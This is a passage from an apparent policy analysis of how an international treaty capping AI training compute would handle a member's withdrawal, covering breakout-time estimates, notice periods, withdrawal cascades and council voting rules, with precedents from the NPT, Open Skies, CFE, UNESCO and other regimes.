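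The council could also ask a party questions. Under the draft, the party has 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to clarify the matter, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A state may lie, but if it says that a shipment of chips went to a hospital network and power records show a new load at a military base, the council has learned something about the state's intentions.

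National intelligence would be harder to obtain. Scher and colleagues say an intelligence service for their proposed agreement would be unprecedented, and they do not include one. The technical body that coordinates verification receives what the parties choose to share. The United States and China each run an independent verification effort and receive everything the technical body has. If one of them left, the council would lose that country's intelligence about the rest of the world. Its information about the leaving state would come largely from that state's main rival, which has an interest in exaggerating the danger.

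The IAEA has worked under similar conditions. Intelligence from member states helped it uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month. A council with good intelligence can therefore provoke the exit it was trying to assess, which is another reason to prepare the baseline first.

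Lost money and staff are the easiest effects to measure, since the treaty body's accounts show who pays and who sends inspectors. But the total harm may exceed these losses. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in 2026, says that any training run large enough to need monitoring also needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. If either country left and withdrew its inspectors, nobody could approve legal runs of this size until the remaining members changed the rule.

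### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the day it stops complying, to do what the treaty forbids. For a cap on training compute, a council can estimate it with one formula:

time = FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A reasonable figure for utilization, the share of that speed a training run achieves in practice, is 40 per cent, so each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Sixteen chips would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and reach the cap after about 156 million seconds, or about five years.

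Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. They assume 50 per cent utilization and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed, so their breakout times are shorter by a factor of 2.5. The table gives results under both sets of assumptions, along with Scher and colleagues' view of how hard each cluster would be to find.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions | Difficulty of finding the site |
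|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months | Hard |
| 240 | 4 months | 7 weeks | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

The middle rows should worry a council most. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 240 would have cost about $7.5 million, which almost any government could afford. A state with several hundred chips at a hidden site could exceed the cap within a few months, and inspectors might well fail to find the site in time.

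The formula covers only training time. A real project must also collect data, write code and recover from failures, and chips scattered over many sites would work more slowly than chips at a single site. But a state could do most of the preparation before it gave notice.

A state could also break the cap without building a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, and according to MIRI, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten thousand chips would need about nine and a half months to reach it, compared with three days to break the cap. A council should report both times. The longer estimate will be much less certain because nobody knows where the danger begins.

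A leaving state might also take a shortcut by training an existing model further instead of training a new one from scratch. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can train the model further. The draft therefore also limits further training of these older models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the main cap. A state with 240 chips could exceed this lower limit in 12 days.

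### Why the estimate is so wide

Better algorithms shorten every time in the table. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued, 240 chips could match the result of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 40 days after one year and in 13 days after two. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the trend rate.

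The draft restricts research of this kind, so members should progress more slowly than the trend. A state that leaves is free to resume the research once its notice period ends. If AI systems do much of that research, as Scher and colleagues think possible, the next factor of three might take far less than a year.

Chip counts are uncertain too. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a tenfold uncertainty in the chip count makes breakout time equally uncertain.

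These uncertainties multiply. Suppose inspectors think that a state has between 100 and 1,000 hidden chips:

- With 100 chips at 40 per cent utilization and today's algorithms, the state needs about 290 days.
- With 1,000 chips, it needs 29 days.
- With 1,000 chips on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, it needs 12 days.
- With a further year of algorithmic progress, it needs 4 days.

The longest estimate is 75 times the shortest, so a council that published a single figure, such as "about two months", would mislead its members. It would do better to give the range and say which input matters most, which here is the number of hidden chips. Inspections during the notice period could narrow the estimate of that number.

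### How long the notice period should be

A notice period postpones when a training run becomes lawful but does not slow the run itself. A state with 10,000 chips could break the cap three days after the period ended, whether it had lasted four months or twelve, and a state willing to cheat could do so three days after giving notice. When a large AI power leaves, the period is valuable because it gives the other parties time to inspect, negotiate and prepare. Scher and colleagues would also require the leaving state to remove or disable its large chip clusters during those months.

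By contrast, a small party with no more than 240 chips needs at least four months of training after it stops complying, assuming 40 per cent utilization and today's algorithms. Training would take as long as a three-month notice period with about 320 chips, a six-month period with 160, and a twelve-month period with 80. If the party had fewer chips than this, the other parties would have more time after the exit than before it.

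Finke is unusual in deriving a notice period instead of borrowing one from an older treaty. Finke imagines a non-member that was well behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members must be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. According to the data Finke uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site, which draws as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is planned to take twelve months. Finke uses the shorter figure and recommends four months' notice.

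The argument sets a maximum for the notice period. If the period were longer than four months, a departing member might still be bound by the cap when its rival's data centre opened. A council that has to investigate a departure and try to prevent it wants a minimum, but Finke's scenario does not provide one.

Four months also depends on several assumptions:

- The treaty's limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. This is far above 10²⁴ FLOP, which a few hundred chips could reach in months without a new building.
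- Members cannot reliably predict or prevent the growth of a non-member's compute. If they monitored chip sales well, they would have a longer warning and could accept a longer notice period.
- Construction times stay as they are. Finke notes that they could fall, particularly if the treaty restricts smaller data centres.

If builders could not build faster than the twelve-month plan, the same reasoning would allow a notice period three times as long. The recommendation is therefore sound for the case Finke describes, but it does not apply to the much lower cap in the MIRI draft.

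A four-month notice period would be fairly short. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, using data from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so roughly seven in ten had longer periods. Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of that treaty says three, so Finke's proposed period is one month longer than the NPT's, not two months shorter. The error does not affect Finke's derivation of the four months, which is based on construction times.

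The Vienna Convention's default of twelve months' notice is not a strong guide to practice either. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's later sample depart from it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives the usual argument for a long period, which is that states are more willing to join if their partners cannot leave suddenly to gain an advantage. But a long notice period also delays the protection that an exit clause provides.

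An AI treaty could normally require twelve months' notice of withdrawal but accept four if the council confirmed that a non-member was building a data centre large enough to overtake the members. This would address Finke's concern without giving every departing state the shorter period. It would work only if the council could confirm the construction within weeks, which again depends on satellites and national intelligence.

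### Why one exit can lead to others

Scher and colleagues warn that if one country left their agreement and raced to superintelligence, others might follow. This would be a withdrawal cascade, in which one departure gives other parties reason to leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett develops a theory of when states stay in a treaty that no third party can enforce. He concludes that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the environmental resource.

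A treaty is self-enforcing, as defined by Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, if it meets three conditions:

- Non-members do not want to change their behaviour, given the treaty and its membership.
- Members do not want to change the treaty's obligations, given its membership.
- No state wants to change its decision to join or stay out, given what the others have decided.

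Barrett illustrates this with a game. Six players have €40 each. Unless they contribute €120 between them, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever is left. If all six contribute €20 under a treaty, they avert the loss and each keeps €20.

Now suppose one player leaves. If the catastrophe threatens and the leaver contributes nothing, it has a one in ten chance of keeping its €40, which is worth €4 on average. It would therefore pay up to €36 to prevent the loss. The other five know this, so they contribute only €84, or €16.80 each, and let the leaver pay the remaining €36. They end up with €23.20 each and the leaver with €4. The leaver would have had €20 if it had stayed, so nobody leaves.

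This works because everyone knows that the threshold is exactly €120. Barrett finds that coordination normally collapses if countries are unsure where the threshold is. Each contribution then lowers the risk only a little, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to the others. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports the same pattern in an experiment. Participants coped well with uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold at which it would begin.

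That is a problem for a compute treaty, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The treaty's cap is a definite number, but unlike the €120, it does not mark a known danger point. A government can therefore convince itself, perhaps correctly, that a run slightly above the cap will probably be safe.

The theory fits AI imperfectly. In Barrett's game, the remaining players punish the leaver by contributing less and making it cover the gap. Members of an AI treaty who contributed less would be training larger models, which adds to the danger, and no amount of extra restraint could cancel out a leaver's dangerous model. But an AI treaty needs only a few states, which avoids the problem of large numbers. Game-theory models in Barrett's tradition often predict stable groups of no more than three countries, while many real treaties are much larger, so they are a poor guide to how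 many members will stay. The condition about membership is the most useful part for a council, which can check it again after each departure.

### A cascade among five parties

Suppose that five parties own all the world's AI compute. Each will stay as long as the share outside the treaty does not exceed its tolerance:

| Party | Share of compute | Stays while the uncovered share is at most |
|---|---|---|
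| A | 40% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 35% |
| C | 15% | 60% |
| D | 10% | 80% |
| E | 5% | 90% |

If A leaves, 40 per cent of compute is outside the treaty. That is more than B will tolerate, so B leaves too, and the share outside rises to 70 per cent. It rises to 85 per cent when C leaves and 95 per cent when D leaves, and then E leaves as well. C, D and E would all have stayed if only A had left.

If C leaves instead, 15 per cent of compute is uncovered. Every remaining party tolerates that, so nobody follows. The same is true if only D or only E leaves.

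The effect of an exit also depends on who has already left. After C and D leave, the uncovered share is 25 per cent, the most that A will accept. If E then leaves with its 5 per cent, A leaves too, and then B. E has the least compute of the five, and its exit would be harmless if it came first, but as the third exit it causes the treaty to collapse. A council that judged each departure separately could find all three harmless and miss the collapse.

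Small errors can reverse the result. If B's tolerance were 40 per cent instead of 35, B would stay after A left, and so would everyone else. If the others had declared too few chips and A's true share were 34 per cent, B would also have no reason to leave. The council should run the calculation with a range of shares and tolerances to find out whose decision changes the outcome. In this example it is B's, so the council should talk to B as soon as A gives notice.

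The register can supply the shares but not the tolerances, so the council could ask each party in confidence, before anyone gives notice, which departures would make it reconsider its own membership. But a party might exaggerate its readiness to leave to gain influence over the others. Its answer would be more credible if it had committed itself publicly in a law or in the treaty.

### Linked exits in earlier treaties

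The International Wheat Agreement of 1949 set a threshold above which one country's absence or withdrawal could allow others to withdraw. Exporting countries had promised to sell set quantities of wheat, and importing countries had promised to buy them. If a country responsible for more than 5 per cent of either the guaranteed sales or the guaranteed purchases stayed out or withdrew, a member that considered its interests seriously prejudiced could also withdraw. That member had to give notice before 1 September 1949, or before any earlier date set by the agreement's council with two-thirds majorities of both exporters and importers.

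The right therefore existed only for the opening months, when members were still finding out who would take part. With a permanent version in an AI treaty, the council would know in advance which exits could set off others, but a cascade could also become easier. Among the five parties above, a 5 per cent trigger would let every other party leave after C's exit, even though none of them would otherwise have minded it. A separate limit for each party would fit better, but governments might not want to publish theirs.

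Russia made a public commitment of this kind before the United States left the ABM Treaty. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. When Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, it reserved the right to abandon the agreement if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

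The damage was limited because START II had never entered into force and, three weeks earlier, the two presidents had signed a treaty with a lower limit on deployed warheads. Still, the exit from one treaty ended another. A council that looked only at its own membership would have missed this. An AI council should list the agreements that depend on its treaty, such as export control arrangements or promises to share information about AI incidents, and ask what would happen to each if a state left.

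Under Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from any one of the five powers would end the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, less than 13 years after the signing (not at the end of a 24-year period, as Finke states), and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. The treaty had allotted Japan about 18 per cent of the total battleship tonnage. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker replacement without Japan in March 1936.

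The clause let any member, however small its fleet, end the treaty for everyone by leaving. This may have discouraged exits by making their consequences greater, and it spared the others from staying bound while Japan built freely. But it also removed any chance that they would decide to keep the old limits among themselves. It would be better for an AI treaty to stay in force after an exit and for the remaining parties to decide, based on the council's assessment, whether to keep it.

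All three cases show that governments have long expected one exit to affect others. The wheat agreement created a legal right, Russia acted on a condition it had announced, and the naval treaty ended automatically. None of the cases tests the numerical tolerances in the five-party example.

### What a cascade model cannot predict

The model treats each state's tolerance as fixed, but a government may not know its own until it has to decide. An election can change that tolerance, and so can a new AI system that frightens the public or could provide a military advantage. The model also can't predict when a state will act. B might leave the day after A, or wait two years to see whether A trains anything dangerous.

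States can also leave at around the same time because they are responding to the same outside change. Five of Russia's neighbours gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine-ban treaty, and their shared fear of Russia probably explains this better than the effect of any one exit on the next. A council that wrongly concluded that each exit had caused the next would concentrate on keeping the next member in when it should be dealing with the threat that worried them all.

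Anger is also difficult to model. France's allies knew beforehand that it intended to end part of its NATO commitments in 1966, yet they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it. In the five-party example, B's decision depends only on how much compute is uncovered, but a real government might stay in the treaty to isolate the state that left, or leave because it felt humiliated.

A state that leaves may never exceed the cap, or it might find an algorithm that makes the cap irrelevant for everyone. A council can use chip counts and stated tolerances to judge what the state could do and who might react, but not to predict what the state will do.

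## Who makes the assessment and who votes on it

An effect assessment has no authority until some body adopts it, and the leaving state usually keeps its vote in that body until the notice period ends. If the body decides by consensus, the state can block any finding about its own exit, even one supported by good chip counts. A few treaties have required their members to review a departure together.

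### The Open Skies conferences

The closest precedent is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A state that wants to leave must give at least six months' notice. The treaty text published by the Government of Canada then requires the two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, to convene all the parties between 30 and 60 days after the notice "in order to consider the effect of the withdrawal on this Treaty" (Article XV).

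The depositaries of the Open Skies Treaty have twice convened a conference after a state gave notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020, and the conference met by video 45 days later. According to *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a statement from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), 188 representatives and experts from all 34 parties took part. They discussed how the treaty would operate without the United States, how to share out the observation flights and how the finances would change. Russia gave notice on 18 June 2021. The OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty* (2021) describes a second conference on 20 July with the same agenda and 183 participants from 33 parties, 28 of which gave their views.

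Neither statement mentions a decision, and the treaty gave the conferences little to decide. Article XV does not set a voting rule, require a written finding or let the conference delay an exit. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, in which every party sits, decides how to run the treaty. It can redistribute flights, revise cost shares and change some rules on data without amending the treaty, but only if no party objects. A formal amendment needs every party's approval. A leaving state could therefore block either kind of change until its last day in the treaty. Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* adds that the commission has no court-like procedure for settling disputes.

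A dispute between two members could stop flights for every member of the Treaty on Open Skies. In 2018, Georgia and Russia's dispute prevented agreement on the year's flight quotas, and no regular quota flights took place, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

The United States did not obstruct the others in this way. Davis writes that the July 2020 conference reportedly set up an informal working group under Finland to prepare proposals on the treaty's future. On 5 October, while the United States was still a party, the members agreed the quotas for 2021. The United States had been entitled to 42 flights a year, and Russia moved to Europe the flights it would have made over American territory. The July conference may have made the agreement on quotas easier, but the members would have had to set them that month anyway.

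The conference did not change the American decision to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The United States had said that it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, but Russia denied any violation and the conference had no power to rule on whether there had been one. *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, as saying that many participants spoke of the exit as "something foregone".

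Russia's exit grew out of two questions that were still open in September 2020, after the first conference. It was unclear whether Russia could keep flying over American bases in Europe, and whether America's allies would pass the treaty's images to Washington. Russia demanded written guarantees on both points. On 22 December it gave the other parties until 1 January to accept its terms on data, and 16 European states refused on 30 December. *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that Ryabkov said "The train has left" at the second conference, more than six months later.

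Guarantees might not have kept Russia in the treaty, since it may have wanted to leave once the United States had left. But the first conference was the time to find out whether they would. An AI council reviewing one state's exit should have to ask each remaining party what it needs to stay, and should set a date for responding to each party.

### Reviews by UNESCO and other bodies

UNESCO's review led to more decisions, but it came after the member had left. The United States gave notice in December 1983 and left on 31 December 1984. The Executive Board, whose 51 members run UNESCO between its general conferences, had asked the Director-General to study the likely consequences. He reported on 28 January 1985, and the Board met from 12 to 17 February. A 1985 collection of documents, *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, reproduces both the study and the decision.

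The study covered the country's legal status, its 143 nationals on the staff and the loss of its contribution, which was about $43 million a year. The Board then:

- invited the United States to return;
- told the Director-General to cut spending on staff and administration and to seek voluntary contributions;
- recommended that no other member's assessed contribution should rise to fill the gap;
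- took the view that a state that leaves loses all the rights of membership, including its share of staff posts;
- authorised facilities for an American observer mission.

The United States could not vote on any of this because its seat on the Board had lapsed with its membership. UNESCO avoided the problem of the departing state's vote, but the study came too late to affect the decision to leave. The delay would be worse for an AI treaty, because a council that waited until an AI power had left might be dealing with a training run already under way, whereas UNESCO's Board was mainly dealing with a funding shortfall.

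UNESCO had acted faster before. When Poland announced its exit in December 1952, the General Conference was in session, and within six days it rejected Poland's accusations and asked the country to reconsider. But this appeal was not based on a study.

A late assessment can lead to large budget cuts, as it did at the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO requires two years' notice of withdrawal, but in June 1977, five months before the United States left, it approved a budget that still assumed American contributions. Its Governing Body then had to cut the programme for 1978–79 by $36.6 million, or 21.7 per cent, including resources equivalent to 302 officials. An AI treaty body that planned in the same way might have to dismiss inspectors when it needed them most.

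The World Health Organization once refused to recognise withdrawals at all. Its constitution has no withdrawal clause, and when the Soviet Union and several allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, its assembly continued to treat them as members and invite them to take part. They still stayed away for years. Similarly, ruling that a state is still a party to an AI treaty would not get inspectors back into the country.

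The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, has the quickest of these reviews. Its depositary must convene a conference within 21 days of a withdrawal notice "to consider questions relating to the withdrawal" (OSCE, *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty*, 2007). Russia gave notice on 9 June 2023, and the Netherlands called the conference for 29 June (Dunay, *After withdrawal, what?*, 2023). Russia still completed its withdrawal on 7 November.

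The conference had little left to save, since Russia had stopped taking part in the treaty in 2007 and had left its consultative group in 2015 (The Moscow Times, 2023). The emergency conference that Russia called in June 2007, before it stopped taking part, was a better opportunity. World Politics Review's *Extraordinary Conference Fails to Achieve Agreement on CFE Treaty Dispute* reports that this meeting did not resolve Russia's complaints. An AI council should be able to review a threatened suspension as well as a formal notice of withdrawal, since a state may stop complying many years before it leaves.

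The remaining CFE parties also drew their own conclusions about the effect of Russia's exit. The NATO members among them announced that they would suspend the treaty. The Government of the Netherlands' *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* record contains a declaration that the exit had made further performance "excessively burdensome and unreasonable", wording that closely follows the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. A court might not accept this argument, but governments will evidently use it. If a council publishes no finding, each party can act on whatever assessment suits it.

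The timing of the conference matters more when the notice period is shorter. Finke recommends four months' notice. The Open Skies rule allows the conference to take place as late as the sixtieth day, which would leave only about two months to act on its findings. The CFE rule would leave more than three months.

### Can the leaving state block the finding?

The voting rules of existing and proposed bodies give very different answers:

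| Body | How it decides | Can a state block a finding about itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council in MIRI's current draft | Consensus | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Council in MIRI's earlier draft | Majority of 15 members for most decisions | No |
| NPT review conference | Consensus | Yes |
| IAEA Board of Governors | Majority of those voting, on most questions | No |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Only if it is a permanent member |
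| EU governments under Article 50(4) | The others decide without the leaving state | No |

The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues begins with two members, the United States and China. All its "proactive" decisions need consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. MIRI explains that during the twelve-month notice period, the council and the technical body may act to ensure that the leaving state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. If the leaving state is the United States or China, it can veto those actions. It can also block the next budget and, if the Director-General's term ends that year, the choice of a successor. The draft obliges a leaving state to cooperate, so such obstruction might well be a breach, but the council would need consensus to declare one.

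Scher and colleagues chose this rule because they think powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. The council only slightly resembles the Board of Governors, which they say it emulates, because the Board is much larger and has no vetoes.

The council has only two members, and abolishing the veto would not help until it has more. If China gave notice of withdrawal and lost its vote, the United States would be judging its main rival alone, and few other governments would treat the result as neutral. The draft lets the two founders add members, or invite other parties to join the council's discussions and see sensitive information without voting. Those parties could at least tell other governments whether the evidence was sound.

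The Director-General has one power that does not need prior consent. In an emergency, they can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that the rules cover, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The technical body could therefore respond on the day a state gave notice, but without council approval the change would lapse with eleven months of the notice period left.

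MIRI's earlier draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, has a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats, and the conference of all parties elects the other ten for two-year terms. Most decisions, including approval of short-notice inspections, need a majority. For technical changes, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. No member has a veto, so a departing great power would have one vote in 15. Its best tactic might be a boycott, because the quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, and the departing state could prevent a vote by persuading five others to stay away too.

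### Two rules applied to Iran

A body that decides by majority vote considered Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, and one that requires consensus considered it in 2026, with very different results.

The IAEA's Board of Governors decides most questions by a majority of the members voting. On 12 June 2025 it found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material. Nineteen members voted for the resolution. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote. Iran had no seat on the Board at the time, but under a consensus rule any of the three opponents could have blocked the finding.

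NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus. The conference that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that many states wanted the document to express concern about the Board's finding. The last draft had one remaining bracketed paragraph, which included a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and never put the text forward, so no state had to object formally.

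Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. In all three failures, a state was protecting itself or its policy from the other parties' judgement.

The need for consensus had also weakened the 2026 text before the conference failed to adopt it. Successive drafts shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed, including criticism of growing arsenals and references to a successor to New START. The conference president also dropped the paragraph on North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, apparently because Russia objected. Under a consensus rule, removing the departing state's vote would therefore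 not be enough, because a friendly government could object in its place. On the final day, the United States proposed saving seven less disputed paragraphs as a separate decision. Russia and China opposed the proposal, which also failed.

Voting rules may not fully explain the different outcomes, because the Board had to decide one question while the conference had to agree on a document covering the whole treaty. The Board also reached its finding without getting the cooperation it wanted. Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and Iran then cut back its work with the inspectors and renewed its threats to leave the NPT.

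The Board has also ruled against a great power. On 3 March 2022 it voted 26 to two, with five abstentions, to call on Russia to stop its actions at Ukraine's nuclear sites. Russia cast one of the two votes against. Its forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant the next day, but it did not leave the IAEA. Majority voting can produce an honest finding about a powerful state, but the state may ignore it.

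### The Security Council and the European Union

The IAEA's Board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, and a state leaving the NPT must also notify the Council. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its substantive decisions. These are also the five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons, so the Council could respond if a non-nuclear state left, but any of the five could veto a response to its own withdrawal. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on settling it peacefully, but members have seldom applied that rule.

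The United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto enforcement measures. If an AI treaty sent withdrawal disputes to the Council, there would be no remedy when either country withdrew, and those are the two cases where a remedy would matter most.

The European Union has the clearest rule for excluding a state that is leaving. Article 50(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars that state's representative from the other governments' discussions and decisions about its exit. Those governments approve a withdrawal agreement by a qualified majority of at least 72 per cent of them, representing at least 65 per cent of their combined population. When the United Kingdom left, the agreement needed the support of at least 20 of the other 27 governments. During the Brexit talks, the United Kingdom still voted on ordinary EU business, and its members of the European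 Parliament could vote on the agreement itself. The exclusion was narrow, which probably made it easier to accept.

Article 50(4) lets the remaining states settle a common negotiating position, but they do not have to judge whether the exit is justified or how dangerous it is. EU governments also adopted the rule years before the British referendum, when any of them might have become the state leaving or one of those remaining. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would know from the start whose exit the rule was mainly meant to cover.

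### Ways around the veto

**Excluding the leaver's vote.** Under the Vienna Convention, the other parties to a treaty can respond to a material breach by unanimous agreement, without the violator's vote. The OSCE's predecessor adopted a similar exception to consensus in January 1992, for clear and gross violations of its commitments, and used it to suspend Yugoslavia that July. The same rule would not have worked against Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Belarus could have blocked consensus. An AI council would do better to exclude the leaver and require a large majority of the remaining members. On a council of 15, for example, the treaty could require ten of the other 14 votes. The leaver would then need five allies to block a finding, and its opponents would need support well beyond their own bloc to adopt one.

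A great power may refuse to join a body that can rule on it without its vote, though the Chemical Weapons Convention is some evidence against this. If one party to the convention asks for a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither of the two parties may vote. The United States, Russia and China all ratified the convention with that rule in it. But no party has ever requested such an inspection, so the rule has not yet been used against any of them. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a challenge inspection would instead need a vote in favor to go ahead.

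UNESCO's Director-General wrote the study, and the Executive Board decided what to do about it. In an AI treaty, the technical secretariat could likewise publish the effect assessment without a vote, and the council would vote only on the response. A great power has less to fear from a report that imposes nothing, particularly if it may publish a reply alongside. MIRI's current draft is unclear on whether such a report would count as a "decision" that a council member could veto, so the text would have to rule this out.

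This arrangement shifts the dispute to the people who write the report. They would still depend on intelligence from rival states, and engineers are not especially well placed to judge what other governments will tolerate. A great power that could not veto the report might try to choose who writes it or keep the post vacant.

**Adoption unless all object.** The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts the rulings of its dispute panels unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so the loser cannot block a ruling alone. But the WTO appoints the judges of its Appellate Body by ordinary consensus. The United States, which thought the judges had exceeded their powers, blocked new appointments, and from December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals. A state may therefore join, lose cases and then disable the institution from inside, which is another form of the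 great-power objection. An AI treaty with this rule should let the head of the secretariat stay in office until a successor takes over.

A treaty can also make the consequences of a notice of withdrawal automatic, so that no vote is needed. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a pact with "shared warning signs and enforceable brakes" that does not depend on trust between the two countries. The Security Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal had an automatic trigger. If a participating state complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could bring the sanctions back but could not block them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September,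 although Russia and China rejected this as invalid.

The permanent members accepted that trigger when the target was Iran, but they would probably be much warier of one aimed at themselves. Triggers are also crude, since no fixed number can distinguish a state that leaves to race ahead from one that leaves because of a budget dispute. A trigger that released the other parties from the cap could even start the cascade the council wanted to prevent. Automating only the procedure would be safer. A notice from any party could lead at once to a new chip register, extra inspections and a conference within 21 days. The leaving state would have accepted those steps when it joined, so they would not require its consent again.

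### What a great power might accept

The United States, Russia and China have all joined bodies that can make findings against them by majority vote, such as the IAEA. But the IAEA's Board cannot impose sanctions on them, and each can veto sanctions in the Security Council. They seem more willing to accept an unwelcome finding than a penalty they cannot block. This is an inference from other regimes, and no government has yet had to decide whether to accept such a council for AI.

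If the pattern holds, negotiators could probably agree on a council that assesses an exit without the leaving state's vote, provided that its finding does not automatically trigger sanctions. The veto in MIRI's proposal would then apply only to collective penalties. The finding could still matter a good deal. If China gave notice and the council found, with support from states friendly to both sides, that China would need at least two years to reach a dangerous level of training with its remaining chips, the United States would have a reason to stay in the treaty while talks continued. If the council found that China needed only two months, the United States would probably act on that whether or not China had a veto.

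## What consultation and persuasion can and cannot do

Once a council has a finding on a state's exit, it can present the finding to the state through consultation, meaning talks that a treaty requires or permits. In these talks the council can ask and argue but cannot compel. Consultation can correct a mistake of fact, for example when a government is leaving because it wrongly believes a rival has a secret data centre. It can remind a government how leaving would damage its reputation. It can also make a bargain possible, because the government may reveal what it would accept in return for staying.

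Only correcting a mistake and pointing out a drawback count as persuasion, because in both cases the government changes its mind without being offered anything new. In a bargain, the other parties have to give something up. To persuade, a council needs access to the government and good evidence, and to bargain it also needs members that are willing to make concessions.

### Management or enforcement

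Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about how much dialogue can achieve. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often they fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or officials to carry it out, or the required changes take longer than expected. Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

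Four years after the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

For harder cases, Chayes and Chayes describe "jawboning", in which the other parties ask a suspected violator to explain itself and examine each excuse in turn. If none holds up, the state has to either comply or openly flout its obligation, which they think is uncomfortable even for a great power. Their main example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, but this one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet Union maintained for years that it was for tracking objects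 in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

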